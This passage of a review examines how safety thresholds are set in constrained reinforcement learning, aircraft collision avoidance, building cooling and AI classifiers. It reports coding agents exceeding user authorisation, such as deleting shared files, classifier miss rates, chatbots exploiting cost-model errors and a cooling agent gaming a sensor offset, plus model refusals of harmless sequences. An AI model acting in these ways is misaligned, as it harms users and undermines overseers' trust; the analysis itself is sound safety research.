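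They also trained language models to solve school mathematics problems as briefly as possible while meeting a target for correct answers:

| Model size (parameters) | Target for correct answers | Correct answers in testing | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 257 |

All three models met their targets on the training problems but missed them on new problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because Girgis and colleagues gave larger models stricter targets to avoid setting targets a model couldn't meet.

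The gap was wider in simulated driving. A model that plans a car's path from images and text was fine-tuned with a 1 per cent limit on each of three violations: at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, and driving in the wrong direction. In difficult test scenes, the violation rates were 4.3, 7.2 and 1.1 per cent. In artificially altered scenes, they were 14.7, 17.0 and 10.3 per cent. The training still improved the model in the unaltered scenes, where the rate of leaving the drivable area fell from 21.1 to 7.2 per cent. Its score for progress along the route fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

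A threshold the model cannot meet can stop training altogether. In this method, the multipliers and the weight on reward add up to 1. If the model can never meet one limit, that limit's multiplier keeps growing towards 1, and the reward and the other limits lose their influence. Tightening a threshold slightly beyond what the model can achieve could therefore affect everything it learns.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses the same algorithm for language-model agents that choose clinical actions. It also removes inadmissible actions from the agent's options at every step, so the average limit applies only to the remaining actions.

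### Robot-control models

*SafeDojo* (2026) adapts constrained GRPO to robot arms. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It trains inside a learned video simulator, where a small network predicts the probability that each step will bring the arm into contact with an obstacle. The limit of 0.2 applies to the average of an attempt's 16 highest probabilities.

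An attempt with three certain contacts and no risk at any other step would have a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, and would meet this limit. The limit therefore doesn't restrict collisions to one attempt in five. The tests, in contrast, count any contact as a collision. Averaged over 16 simulated tasks, the arm hit an obstacle in 27 per cent of attempts after training, compared with 36 per cent before. It completed the task without a collision in 53 per cent of attempts, up from 39 per cent.

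The experiments vary the starting value of the multiplier but not the limit. On one task, raising the starting multiplier from 0.1 to 0.2 increased task success from 46 to 74 per cent and collision-free success from 38 to 58 per cent. At a starting value of 0.6, these rates were 36 and 26 per cent.

Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier had little time to move away from a poor starting value. Each update changes it by 0.05 times the excess cost. Over 20 updates, loosening the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower the multiplier by at most 0.1 if costs stayed the same, which is the difference between the starting values of 0.1 and 0.2. In the version selected for use, the predicted cost was 0.101, so the limit was slack by then. Training used no reference penalty, although GRPO restricts how much each update can change the policy.

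In 50 trials with real robots, the trained arm completed 70 per cent of tasks without touching the obstacle, compared with 10 per cent before training. However, *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't prove that the robot meets the original safety limit in use.

### What a threshold on a learned score means

Even the cost scale of Dai and colleagues, which has a meaningful zero, is hard to interpret once the scores are averaged, because very different sets of answers can have the same average. If every answer has a cost of −3, the cost model gives each one about a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. If 90 per cent of answers have a cost of −4 and the rest have a cost of 6, the average is also −3, but the cost model rates a tenth of the answers as almost certainly unsafe. A chatbot can thus offset harmful answers by making its harmless ones score as even safer,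 a problem that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation".

A cost model trained only on rankings has no fixed zero, because adding 5 to the cost of every answer to a particular prompt leaves the rankings unchanged. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring their margin from the reference model's cost, which also rises by 5, so the change cancels out. The margin is still in the cost model's units, so the designer has to find out separately how much harm it prevents.

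The same threshold can also set a different limit when designers retrain the cost model. Dai and colleagues used a threshold of −3 in their second and third rounds, but with a different cost model each time. From the second round, they penalised large scores when training the cost model, which pulls costs towards zero and so makes −3 harder to reach. Designers can compare thresholds only if they use one cost model for all of them.

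Errors in the cost model matter more as training continues. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that a learned reward score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that strong optimisation can lead a model to systematically exploit small errors in a score.

The two-answer case shows how this could happen with a harm limit. Suppose the reference model gives the safe answer half the time, a risky answer that the cost model recognises 45 per cent of the time, and an equally risky answer that the cost model mistakes for safe 5 per cent of the time. Both risky answers have r = 1, and β is again 0.5:

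| Limit on scored harm | Recognised risky answers | Missed risky answers | All risky answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79% | 9% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 34% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 38% | 48% |
| 0 | 0% | 42% | 42% |

Under a limit of 0.1, almost half of the answers are risky, although the limit appears to allow only one in ten. Tightening the limit still reduces actual harm, but only by about 0.6 percentage points for each point of scored harm removed. The chatbot shifts to the undetected risky answer because it earns as much reward as the detected one and is scored as harmless.

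The cost models of Dai and colleagues correctly classified between 85 and 96 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe, so errors of this kind were possible. Their figure of 2.45 per cent harmful answers is reassuring because it comes from people who read the final chatbot's answers, not from the cost model. Before the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers, and they trained each new cost model on newly labelled answers.

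## Thresholds in deployed systems

Some operators of automated systems give the agent a safety limit during training, so that it learns to plan within it. Others leave the agent unchanged and use a separate check that blocks any output beyond a cut-off. If an operator moves a limit that the agent has learned to plan within, the agent may change its whole course of action. Moving a cut-off changes which outputs get through, but the agent keeps proposing the same outputs unless someone retrains it or it reacts to being blocked.

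### A bitrate target at YouTube

Video compression is a useful comparison because exceeding the size limit harms no one, so engineers can vary the limit freely. A video's bitrate is the number of bits it uses per second. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes more bandwidth. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used MuZero, an algorithm DeepMind developed for games, to train an agent to decide how strongly to compress each frame. The user sets a target bitrate, and the agent has to make the picture as good as possible without exceeding the target over the whole clip. The agent receives as inputs the target and the share of the budget it has already used.

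The agent trained at five targets between 256 and 768 kilobits per second. Mandhane and colleagues then tested it on 3,062 five-second clips at nine targets in the same range, four of which were new to it:

| Controller | Clips over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| MuZero agent | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| MuZero agent with a Lagrange multiplier | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |

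The figures pool all nine targets, but an agent that ignored the target could not have come within 5 per cent of it so often. The agent also planned ahead. In one clip the scene changes near the end. By then the standard software had used up its bit budget and had to encode the last frames badly, but the agent had saved bits over the first 140 frames and encoded the new scene reasonably well. Fortune (2022) reported that the agent often ignored engineers' rule of thumb to give the most bits to the first frame of a scene and then to a reference frame about ten frames later.

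The version with a Lagrange multiplier did much worse. About 74 per cent of its clips used less than 95 per cent of the budget, and most of the others overshot badly. Mandhane and colleagues explain that no single multiplier suits every video and target, and add that this version was hard to tune. Their main agent has no multiplier. Each episode counts as a win or a loss against the agent's own past average on the same clip and target. The comparison is based on overshoot first and then, if neither overshoots, on picture quality.

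In a variant of the agent, the quality score (in decibels) was reduced by 0.005 per unit of overshoot, because that was roughly the average slope of quality against bitrate in the training videos. This slope is a shadow price, the quality gained by raising the bitrate target by one unit. If the unit is one kilobit per second, raising the target from 512 to 576 would add about 0.3 decibels on an average video. The same increase would presumably add more at lower targets, where the curve is steeper.

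DeepMind announced in *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) that the agent was running on part of YouTube's live traffic and had reduced bitrate by 4 per cent on average. The announcement doesn't describe how YouTube chose its targets or any experiment in which YouTube varied them. The evidence on changing the target therefore comes from the tests before deployment.

### Water temperature limits in two buildings

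Large buildings often use a chiller plant to supply cold water to the air-conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran two such plants for three months each, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The agent had to minimise energy use while respecting 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings such as water temperature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

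Every five minutes, the agent considers up to 100,000 possible actions. Ten neural networks predict how much energy each would use and what the sensors would read over the next 15 minutes. A filter then keeps an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions for a limited reading, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α is 1. If the limit is 45°F (7.2°C) and σ is 0.5, the predicted temperature must be 44.5°F or lower. The safety margin therefore widens automatically when the networks disagree. From the remaining actions, the agent usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

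This arrangement falls between a trained limit and a cut-off on outputs. The networks learn to predict readings rather than to obey a limit, so an operator can change u without retraining, and the change takes effect at the next decision. But the agent searches for the best action within the limit, whereas a cut-off only rejects bad ones.

The facility managers and Trane, a building controls supplier, worked out the limits with the developers. These were meant to keep occupants comfortable and the equipment safe. The managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance, and some of the limits turned out to be wrong.

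Luo and colleagues discovered this in several ways. Sometimes the limits conflicted and the filter left no action at all. At other times the older rule-based controller took an action that the agent would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. This is a practical test of whether a limit is binding, and the developers and Trane relaxed limits as a result. Some limits were so tight that both the agent and the rule-based controller broke them.

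The experiments saved 9 per cent of energy on the campus and 13 per cent in the commercial complex, compared with the older controller. Luo and colleagues don't report how far they moved each limit or how much energy that saved. The savings grew over time, which they attribute to more data, software fixes or cooler weather. The looser limits may also have contributed. They say they couldn't feasibly test any one change separately, because each version would have had to run long enough to cover a range of weather and demand.

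The effect of a temperature limit also depends on the sensor that measures it. At one point the supply water could be no warmer than 45°F, and the agent saved energy by keeping it as warm as possible. The chillers' sensors read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, so the agent learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction. If the supply sensor was the faulty one, though, the water was warmer than the managers intended.

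A second threshold protected against failures of the first. The older controller took over automatically if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. A person then had to flip a switch to let the agent resume.

### Alerts and collision risk in aircraft

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision seems imminent, issues instructions to climb, descend or hold course. It follows fixed rules, alerting pilots when the predicted time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set values. Frequent unnecessary alerts distract pilots and make them distrust the system, so its designers have to balance alerts against collision risk.

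Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that changing any of these rules or values can affect both quantities in ways that are hard to predict. Even small changes need extensive analysis. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that the latest version of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained few changes.

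ACAS X, the successor to TCAS and now also an accepted international standard, uses penalties instead. Engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process with a large penalty for a near collision (passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. A computer works out the best advice for every situation in advance and stores it in a table. This calculation has no threshold on alerts or risk. The designers did have thresholds to meet, because ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

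Holland and colleagues adjusted the penalties in nine rounds over 15 months. They estimated risk from millions of simulated encounters, and alerts mainly by replaying more than 100,000 encounters recorded in normal traffic:

| Measure | First version, compared with TCAS | Ninth version, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | lower | 59% lower |
| All alerts | fewer | 59% fewer |
| Alerts that disrupt the flight path | more | 28% fewer |
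| Reversals of advice | nearly five times as many | about two thirds fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |

The figure for all alerts comes from the paper's summary and results table, although its text gives 50 per cent in one place.

In one encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any later one infinite, which limits the system to one reversal per encounter. The computer accounts for this limit when it plans. To reduce disruptive alerts, the engineers raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grows with the difference between the advice and the aircraft's current rate of climb or descent. The nine rounds are an example of the trial and error that Ray and colleagues expected from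 fixed penalties.

ACAS X could reduce both risk and alerts because TCAS was well short of the best attainable trade-off between them. Among versions of ACAS X, fewer alerts may have meant more risk. Holland and colleagues say that all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS but give the risk figure only for the last, so the paper doesn't show how each reduction in alerts affected risk. The last version also missed the designers' standard on one measure, strengthening its advice 6 per cent more often than TCAS because it starts with the mildest alert that seems safe.

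The engineers shared the decision on the final balance with other groups. Katz and colleagues describe standards committees in the United States and Europe where regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers must reach a consensus. Aviation authorities then certify the equipment.

### An altitude below which the system gives no advice

The collision-avoidance system also has altitude cut-offs below which it withholds advice to climb or descend, presumably because sudden manoeuvres near the ground are dangerous and normal traffic there is close together. ACAS X applies at least part of this restriction when it looks up advice in its table, so the stored advice was computed without accounting for that part.

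Operators have changed this kind of threshold before. Katz and colleagues report that, before the general introduction of TCAS, a trial in normal service led to a higher altitude limit for alerts.

In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed but gave no advice to climb or descend because of its altitude limits (AVweb, *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*). *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (NTSB, 2026) concluded that these limits could be lower for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X that replaces TCAS. The NTSB recommended exploring such a change (AIN, 2026).

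Lawmakers have been slower to act. One bill would only require an evaluation of whether lower altitudes are feasible, and the NTSB said this did not fully implement its recommendation. Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reports that Congress left for its August 2026 recess without agreeing on a final aviation safety bill. No published record compares in-service collisions or unnecessary alerts at two settings of the altitude limit.

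### Classifier cut-offs on a coding agent

A safety classifier usually scores each output by how dangerous it seems and blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off reduces the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous outputs that get through, but raises the wrongful-block rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that are blocked.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or modified files. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many users had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a classifier checks the riskier actions. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, first decides whether to flag each one. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same information, and the system blocks the action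 only if this check agrees. The wording of the instructions, rather than a numerical threshold, determines how strict the system is.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

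In all 52 cases, the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, for example by deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic's engineers also used these cases to set the filter's strictness, so its 6.6 per cent figure probably makes it look somewhat better than it is.

Comparing the two columns is close to an experiment on moving a cut-off, because both versions checked the same actions. However, the slower check also has the advantage of reasoning before it answers, so the cut-off isn't the only difference between them.

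If 100,000 actions reach the classifier and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, there are 100 dangerous actions and 99,900 harmless ones. The fast filter alone would miss about 7 of the dangerous actions and block 8,492 of the harmless ones. The full system would miss 17 and block 400. The stricter setting therefore catches about 10 more dangerous actions and blocks 8,092 more harmless ones, or 778 for each extra catch.

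The base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous, makes a large difference to this price:

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Missed, filter alone | Missed, full system | Extra wrongful blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 66 | 170 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 17 | 778 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 7,788 |

The stricter setting is worthwhile only if missing one dangerous action is worse than that many wrongful blocks. The share of blocks that are justified also depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 17 per cent of the full system's blocks would stop a dangerous action, compared with 1 per cent for the filter alone. A designer needs the base rate as well as both error rates to calculate these percentages.

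A single wrongful block does little harm in this system, because the agent learns the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. But after 20 blocks in a session, the system asks the user to intervene. If every action were harmless, the filter alone would reach 20 blocks after about 235 classified actions, and the full system after about 5,000. Using the filter alone, which is the stricter setting, would therefore bring back many of the interruptions Anthropic wanted to remove.

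Anthropic later changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it protects. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on a set of deliberately difficult cases fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among the cases in that set that the developers had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic gives no wrongful-block rate for the new version, so the improvement could come from better judgement, greater strictness or both.

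Users can move the boundary too. Anthropic lets organisations list the code repositories, storage and domains they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine work with them. Anthropic has not published error rates from before and after such changes.

### One cut-off, many error rates

The same classifier can have very different error rates on different material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on safeguards for chat models, reports that its classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a much harder set. An operator who had set the cut-off using ordinary traffic would not have expected the second figure. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of protection, so part of the error came from the classifiers' limited ability rather than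 the cut-off.

Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, on tasks such as cleaning up files or cancelling jobs. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 per cent). Both rates are far higher than Anthropic's own figures. Because the researchers made the tasks deliberately ambiguous, neither set of figures predicts the error rate for a user whose requests are easier to judge than theirs but harder than those behind Anthropic's figures.

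Some models decline dangerous requests without a separate classifier, so the operator has no cut-off to adjust. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83 per cent of toxin sequences and 38 per cent of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent and 7 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either kind. Either Opus is better than Sonnet at telling the two kinds apart, or Sonnet applies a much stricter standard that catches few extra toxins. The measured detection rate also changes about tenfold depending on whether researchers count refusals as detections or exclude them.

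### Rare failures and simultaneous changes

Collisions between airliners are so rare that accident records can hardly be used to measure the effect of a changed threshold. Katz and colleagues put the rate at about one per 650 million flight hours, with more than 75 million hours flown each year. That is roughly one collision every nine years. If collisions occur independently at this rate, the chance of five years without one is about 56 per cent. If a new alert threshold doubled the risk, the chance would still be 32 per cent, so five years without a collision would be weak evidence that the change was safe.

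Unnecessary alerts occur every day, and the equipment broadcasts a report each time it advises a manoeuvre. Regulators can therefore see quickly whether a looser threshold reduces alerts, but they may wait decades to see whether it causes collisions. This difference could lead them to keep loosening the threshold until an accident draws attention to it.

Fewer than one in ten near collisions ends in a collision, so counting near collisions gives researchers more than ten times as many events to study. They then have to assume that a new threshold does not change this proportion. Simulation provides millions of encounters, but its risk estimates depend on how accurately it models the behaviour of pilots and aircraft.

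Even where harm is common enough to count, thresholds are hard to compare because other things differ too. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A controlled test avoids this problem. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command partway through a coding session and ran the classifier on the same commands. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. But the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual.

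To compare the agent with the older controller, Luo and colleagues alternated between them daily, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. Operators could use the same method to compare two water temperature limits, and it would work equally well because a change in energy use shows up within hours. It would be of little use for the altitude limit on collision advice, where a difference in collisions might take decades to appear.

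## How designers choose the number

Managers helped Luo and colleagues set limits for the cooling plants. They could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but some of their numbers turned out to be wrong. Researchers who train simulated robots have no managers to ask, and many take their thresholds from earlier research.

### A limit inherited from a benchmark

Ray and colleagues give no reason for the limit of 25 that they used in Safety Gym. Later researchers reused it, including Tetteh and Fleming, and Tomilin and colleagues. The sample code on the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also sets the cost limit to 25.

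A shared limit lets researchers compare algorithms across papers, which is a good reason to keep it in a benchmark. But the same limit can be much more severe in one task than in another. Safety Gym has a sparser version of each task and a denser one with more hazards. With the limit at 25 in both, PPO agents with a Lagrange multiplier earned 35 per cent of the unconstrained return in the sparser versions and 13 per cent in the denser ones. Some of that difference may come from harder training rather than the limit itself.

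The number also has no link to an acceptable level of harm. In Safety Gym, touching a fragile vase and entering a danger zone both add 1 to the cost, and nobody has explained why 25 such events would be tolerable but 30 would not. A designer who copies the default into a real application is using a figure meant only for comparing algorithms.

### Scaling the limit to the task

Designers can also base the threshold on how an unconstrained agent behaves. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier researchers who first trained agents without a limit to see what costs were typical, then picked thresholds within that range. This avoids limits that are obviously too loose to affect the agent.

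Setting each agent's threshold at half its unconstrained cost can still leave agents losing different amounts of return. The robot with careful, ordinary and fast routes has an unconstrained cost of 30, so its threshold is 15, and its best return at that threshold is 8.5 out of 10. Without the ordinary route, its unconstrained cost and threshold would be the same, but its best return would be only 6.

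A worse fault of setting a safety limit at half the unconstrained cost is that the limit allows more harm when the task is more dangerous. If the campus becomes twice as crowded and every route's cost doubles, the limit rises from 15 to 30 close passes a day. The designers of ACAS X avoided this by comparing their system with TCAS, the system already in use, rather than with one that ignored safety.

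Roy and colleagues prefer to state the limit as a rate. Each cost is 1 if a specified event happens in a step and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is the share of steps in which the event may happen. A designer can set a limit such as "in lava at most 1 per cent of the time" without training anything first.

### Sweeping the frontier

A designer with enough computing power can estimate the whole return-cost frontier and choose a point on it. Spoor and colleagues did this for their eight tasks and recommend at least two limits for each, from steep and flatter parts of the curve:

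| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Buttons | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker, half-cheetah and ant | 5 and 400 |

The usual limit of 25 is not in the list. Spoor and colleagues intend these limits for testing algorithms, and for that purpose they improve on a single conventional limit, but they are still provisional. Spoor and colleagues compared their training methods at only five of the 17 recommended combinations of task and limit. The lower limit for the circle task may not be very restrictive, since one set of agents had nearly the highest return in the comparison at a cost of about 5. On the button task the curve is almost straight, so its steepness hardly differs between limits of 50 and 150.

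The sweep also takes a lot of computation, with 250 training runs per task at about 23 processor core-hours each, or about 5,750 core-hours per task. A designer who needs only a rough idea could train agents at two or three thresholds and, if they train well, use concavity to bound the returns between those thresholds.

Choosing the point where the curve flattens is sensible if the designer has no view about harm beyond wanting less of it. For the three-route robot, this point is d = 10, which gives 80 per cent of the maximum return for a third of the cost. But the curve flattens at the same place whether a unit of cost represents a scratch on a wall or a broken leg. The frontier shows how much return is possible at each level of harm, and someone still has to decide whether that return justifies the harm.

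### Training below the required limit

Sometimes a regulator or customer has set the limit, and the designer only chooses a stricter threshold for training. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter threshold, because agents that meet a limit on average may still break it in individual runs. They don't test this, but their results allow a rough calculation.

On the button task with a limit of 25, the ordinary multiplier update produced agents with an average cost of 26.7 and a standard deviation of 2.3 between seeds. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, 95 per cent of runs end below 26.7 + 1.64 × 2.3, or about 30.5. If the overshoot and the spread stayed the same, the designer would have to train with a limit of about 19.5 to bring that figure down to 25. By interpolation between the results at limits of 10 and 25, the return would then fall from 5.6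 to about 4.1, or by roughly a quarter.

Testing several trained agents and deploying one that meets the limit may be more efficient. With these figures, about two runs in ten would end at or below 25 without any margin. The designer would need fresh test episodes to confirm the choice, because the selected agent's low measured cost may be partly due to luck.

Neither approach covers a change in conditions. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy its constraints on the training data and break them on new data, though they add that fixed penalties have the same problem. In difficult test scenes, Girgis and colleagues' driving model left the drivable area far more often than its limit allowed, and a margin based on variation between seeds would not have accounted for that.

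### Loosening until the shadow price matches

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, propose letting training adjust the threshold. The designer supplies a provisional threshold d₀ and a relaxation cost h(u), which states how undesirable it is to loosen the threshold by u. This cost is zero when u is zero and grows at least proportionally as u grows. In the notation used here, the problem is

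maximise V(d₀ + u) − h(u) over all u ≥ 0

At the best u, loosening slightly further would gain as much return as it adds in relaxation cost:

shadow price at d₀ + u = h′(u)

where h′ is the slope of h. Hounie and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium, after the way ecosystems adapt to disruption. It exists whenever the frontier is concave, because the shadow price falls or stays level as the threshold loosens, while the marginal relaxation cost rises or stays level.

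For the three-route robot, V(d) is 2 + 0.6d up to d = 10 and 8 + 0.1(d − 10) from there to 30. Suppose the provisional threshold is 4 and the relaxation cost is h(u) = βu²/2, so that h′(u) = βu. With β = 0.2, the condition is 0.2u = 0.6, which gives u = 3 and a final threshold of 7. The robot earns 6.2 and the relaxation cost is 0.9, for a net score of 5.3. Stopping at 6 or going on to 8 would both give 5.2. Other values of β give these results:

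| β | Loosening u | Final threshold | Return | Marginal relaxation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 14 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

At the corner, the final threshold stays at 10 when β changes fivefold, and with β = 0.05 it is 10 for any provisional threshold from 0 to 8. On a straight stretch, however, an error in the designer's provisional threshold carries over in full. With β = 0.2, raising the provisional threshold from 4 to 5 raises the final one from 7 to 8.

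The designer doesn't need to know V, because the Lagrange multiplier λ estimates the shadow price. During training, the algorithm raises u when λ is above h′(u) and lowers u when λ is below h′(u). It updates λ as usual, but measures the excess cost from d₀ + u instead of d₀.

A quadratic relaxation cost has a slope of zero at u = 0, so it loosens every binding threshold at least slightly. A linear cost, h(u) = γu, loosens a threshold only if its shadow price exceeds γ. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), a paper on constraints that apply to every data point, shows that this is the same as capping the multiplier at γ, and uses the cap to relax only a few constraints. With γ = 0.3, the robot's threshold moves to 10 from any lower starting point. Hounie and colleagues note that a linear relaxation cost amounts to a fixed penalty of γ, as long as the final cost isn't below the provisional threshold.

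*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extends the idea to CMDPs, where the provisional thresholds may be impossible to meet. For example, if the robot can't leave its depot without 2 close passes, a threshold of 0 is infeasible. With β = 0.2 and the rest of the frontier shifted by the same 2 passes, the method settles on a threshold of 3. Ding and colleagues prove that their two algorithms converge, and their method can tighten thresholds as well as loosen them. One of their motivating problems is dividing a fixed budget among several users when nobody knows the right shares in advance. In that problem, it is clearly reasonable to loosen a limit that turns out to reduce the reward sharply.

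Loosening limits in this way is less clearly reasonable when they are safety limits. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives that, under a quadratic relaxation cost, each limit loosens by λ/β, where λ is the limit's multiplier and β sets how steep the cost is. The limits that most reduce return therefore loosen most. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) finds the same pattern when fine-tuning language models with a limit for each training example. Suppose a robot has one limit on close passes to pedestrians and another on damage to flower beds, with final multipliers of 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 0.2 for both, the method loosens the pedestrian limit by 3 and the flower-bed limit by 0.5. The designer can prevent this by giving the pedestrian limit a steeper relaxation cost, but must then decide how much return a close pass is worth, and thresholds are appealing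 partly because they avoid that judgement.

With this method too, designers may still have to search for a number. Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024) used it in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* to limit a forecasting model's error at each future time step. They based the provisional limit on the errors of an unconstrained model, tried six levels, and reported the best.

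### Inferring a limit from people

If people already do the task safely, a designer can try to infer the limit from their behaviour. Much of the research on this approach doesn't address what the number should be. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers which actions an expert treats as forbidden and sets the limit for them at zero. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of the field that a limit of zero is common.

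*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) allows budgets above zero, but assumes that the designer knows the expert's reward and has only one constraint to learn. Without these assumptions, many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. For example, a human courier who takes the ordinary route every day may be keeping to a cost limit of 10, or may have no limit but find the fast route so tiring that its reward is 7 instead of 10. Doubling both the cost of every route and the limit would also leave the courier's choices unchanged, so an inferred threshold can only be interpreted together with the cost function inferred with it.

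Even when the rewards and costs are known, the data may fit a wide range of limits. If the courier never mixes routes, taking the ordinary one every day fits any limit from 10 to just below 30. A courier who does mix them would take the fast route on 5 per cent of days under a limit of 11, but would still have about a one in five chance of not taking it at all in 30 days.

People can also judge episodes instead of demonstrating them. Li and colleagues' method moves the choice of threshold from the designer to the labellers, who may be better placed to make it. But labellers judge one episode at a time, while the agent's limit applies to the average across episodes, so an agent that exactly meets the limit could have many episodes that the labellers would call unsafe.

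### Raising the budget from zero

The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed a cautious procedure for impact penalties, which discourage an agent from having large side effects. The designer starts with an impact budget of about zero and raises it in small steps until the agent does something useful. The same procedure works for any cost threshold. It is attractive because the designer only needs to recognise useful behaviour, without having to judge how much harm is acceptable.

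To earn at least 6, the three-route robot needs a threshold of at least 6.67. A designer who raises the threshold one unit at a time stops at 7, which exceeds the minimum by less than one step. Return is concave in the threshold, so no later unit can add more return than the first. Almost no gain from the first few units therefore suggests that the task needs a very high threshold or that training is failing.

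Poor training can lead a designer using this procedure to loosen a limit that was already loose enough. On the push task, the agents that Spoor and colleagues trained at a limit of 10 earned less than half the reward attainable at that cost. In a more extreme case, Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, and their agent obeyed them but never learned to reach its goal. They kept the limits, added a requirement to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, and changed how training weighted the reward. The agent then reached its goal and met all five limits. A designer following the incremental procedure might have concluded from the first result that the limits were too strict.

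A small change in the budget can cause a large change in behaviour. A robot that must take the same route every day switches routes when the budget reaches 10, with no earlier change to warn the designer. If the budget limits the average daily cost, a budget of 1 allows an event with a cost of 1,000 once every 1,000 days, which the designer is unlikely to see during a short trial.

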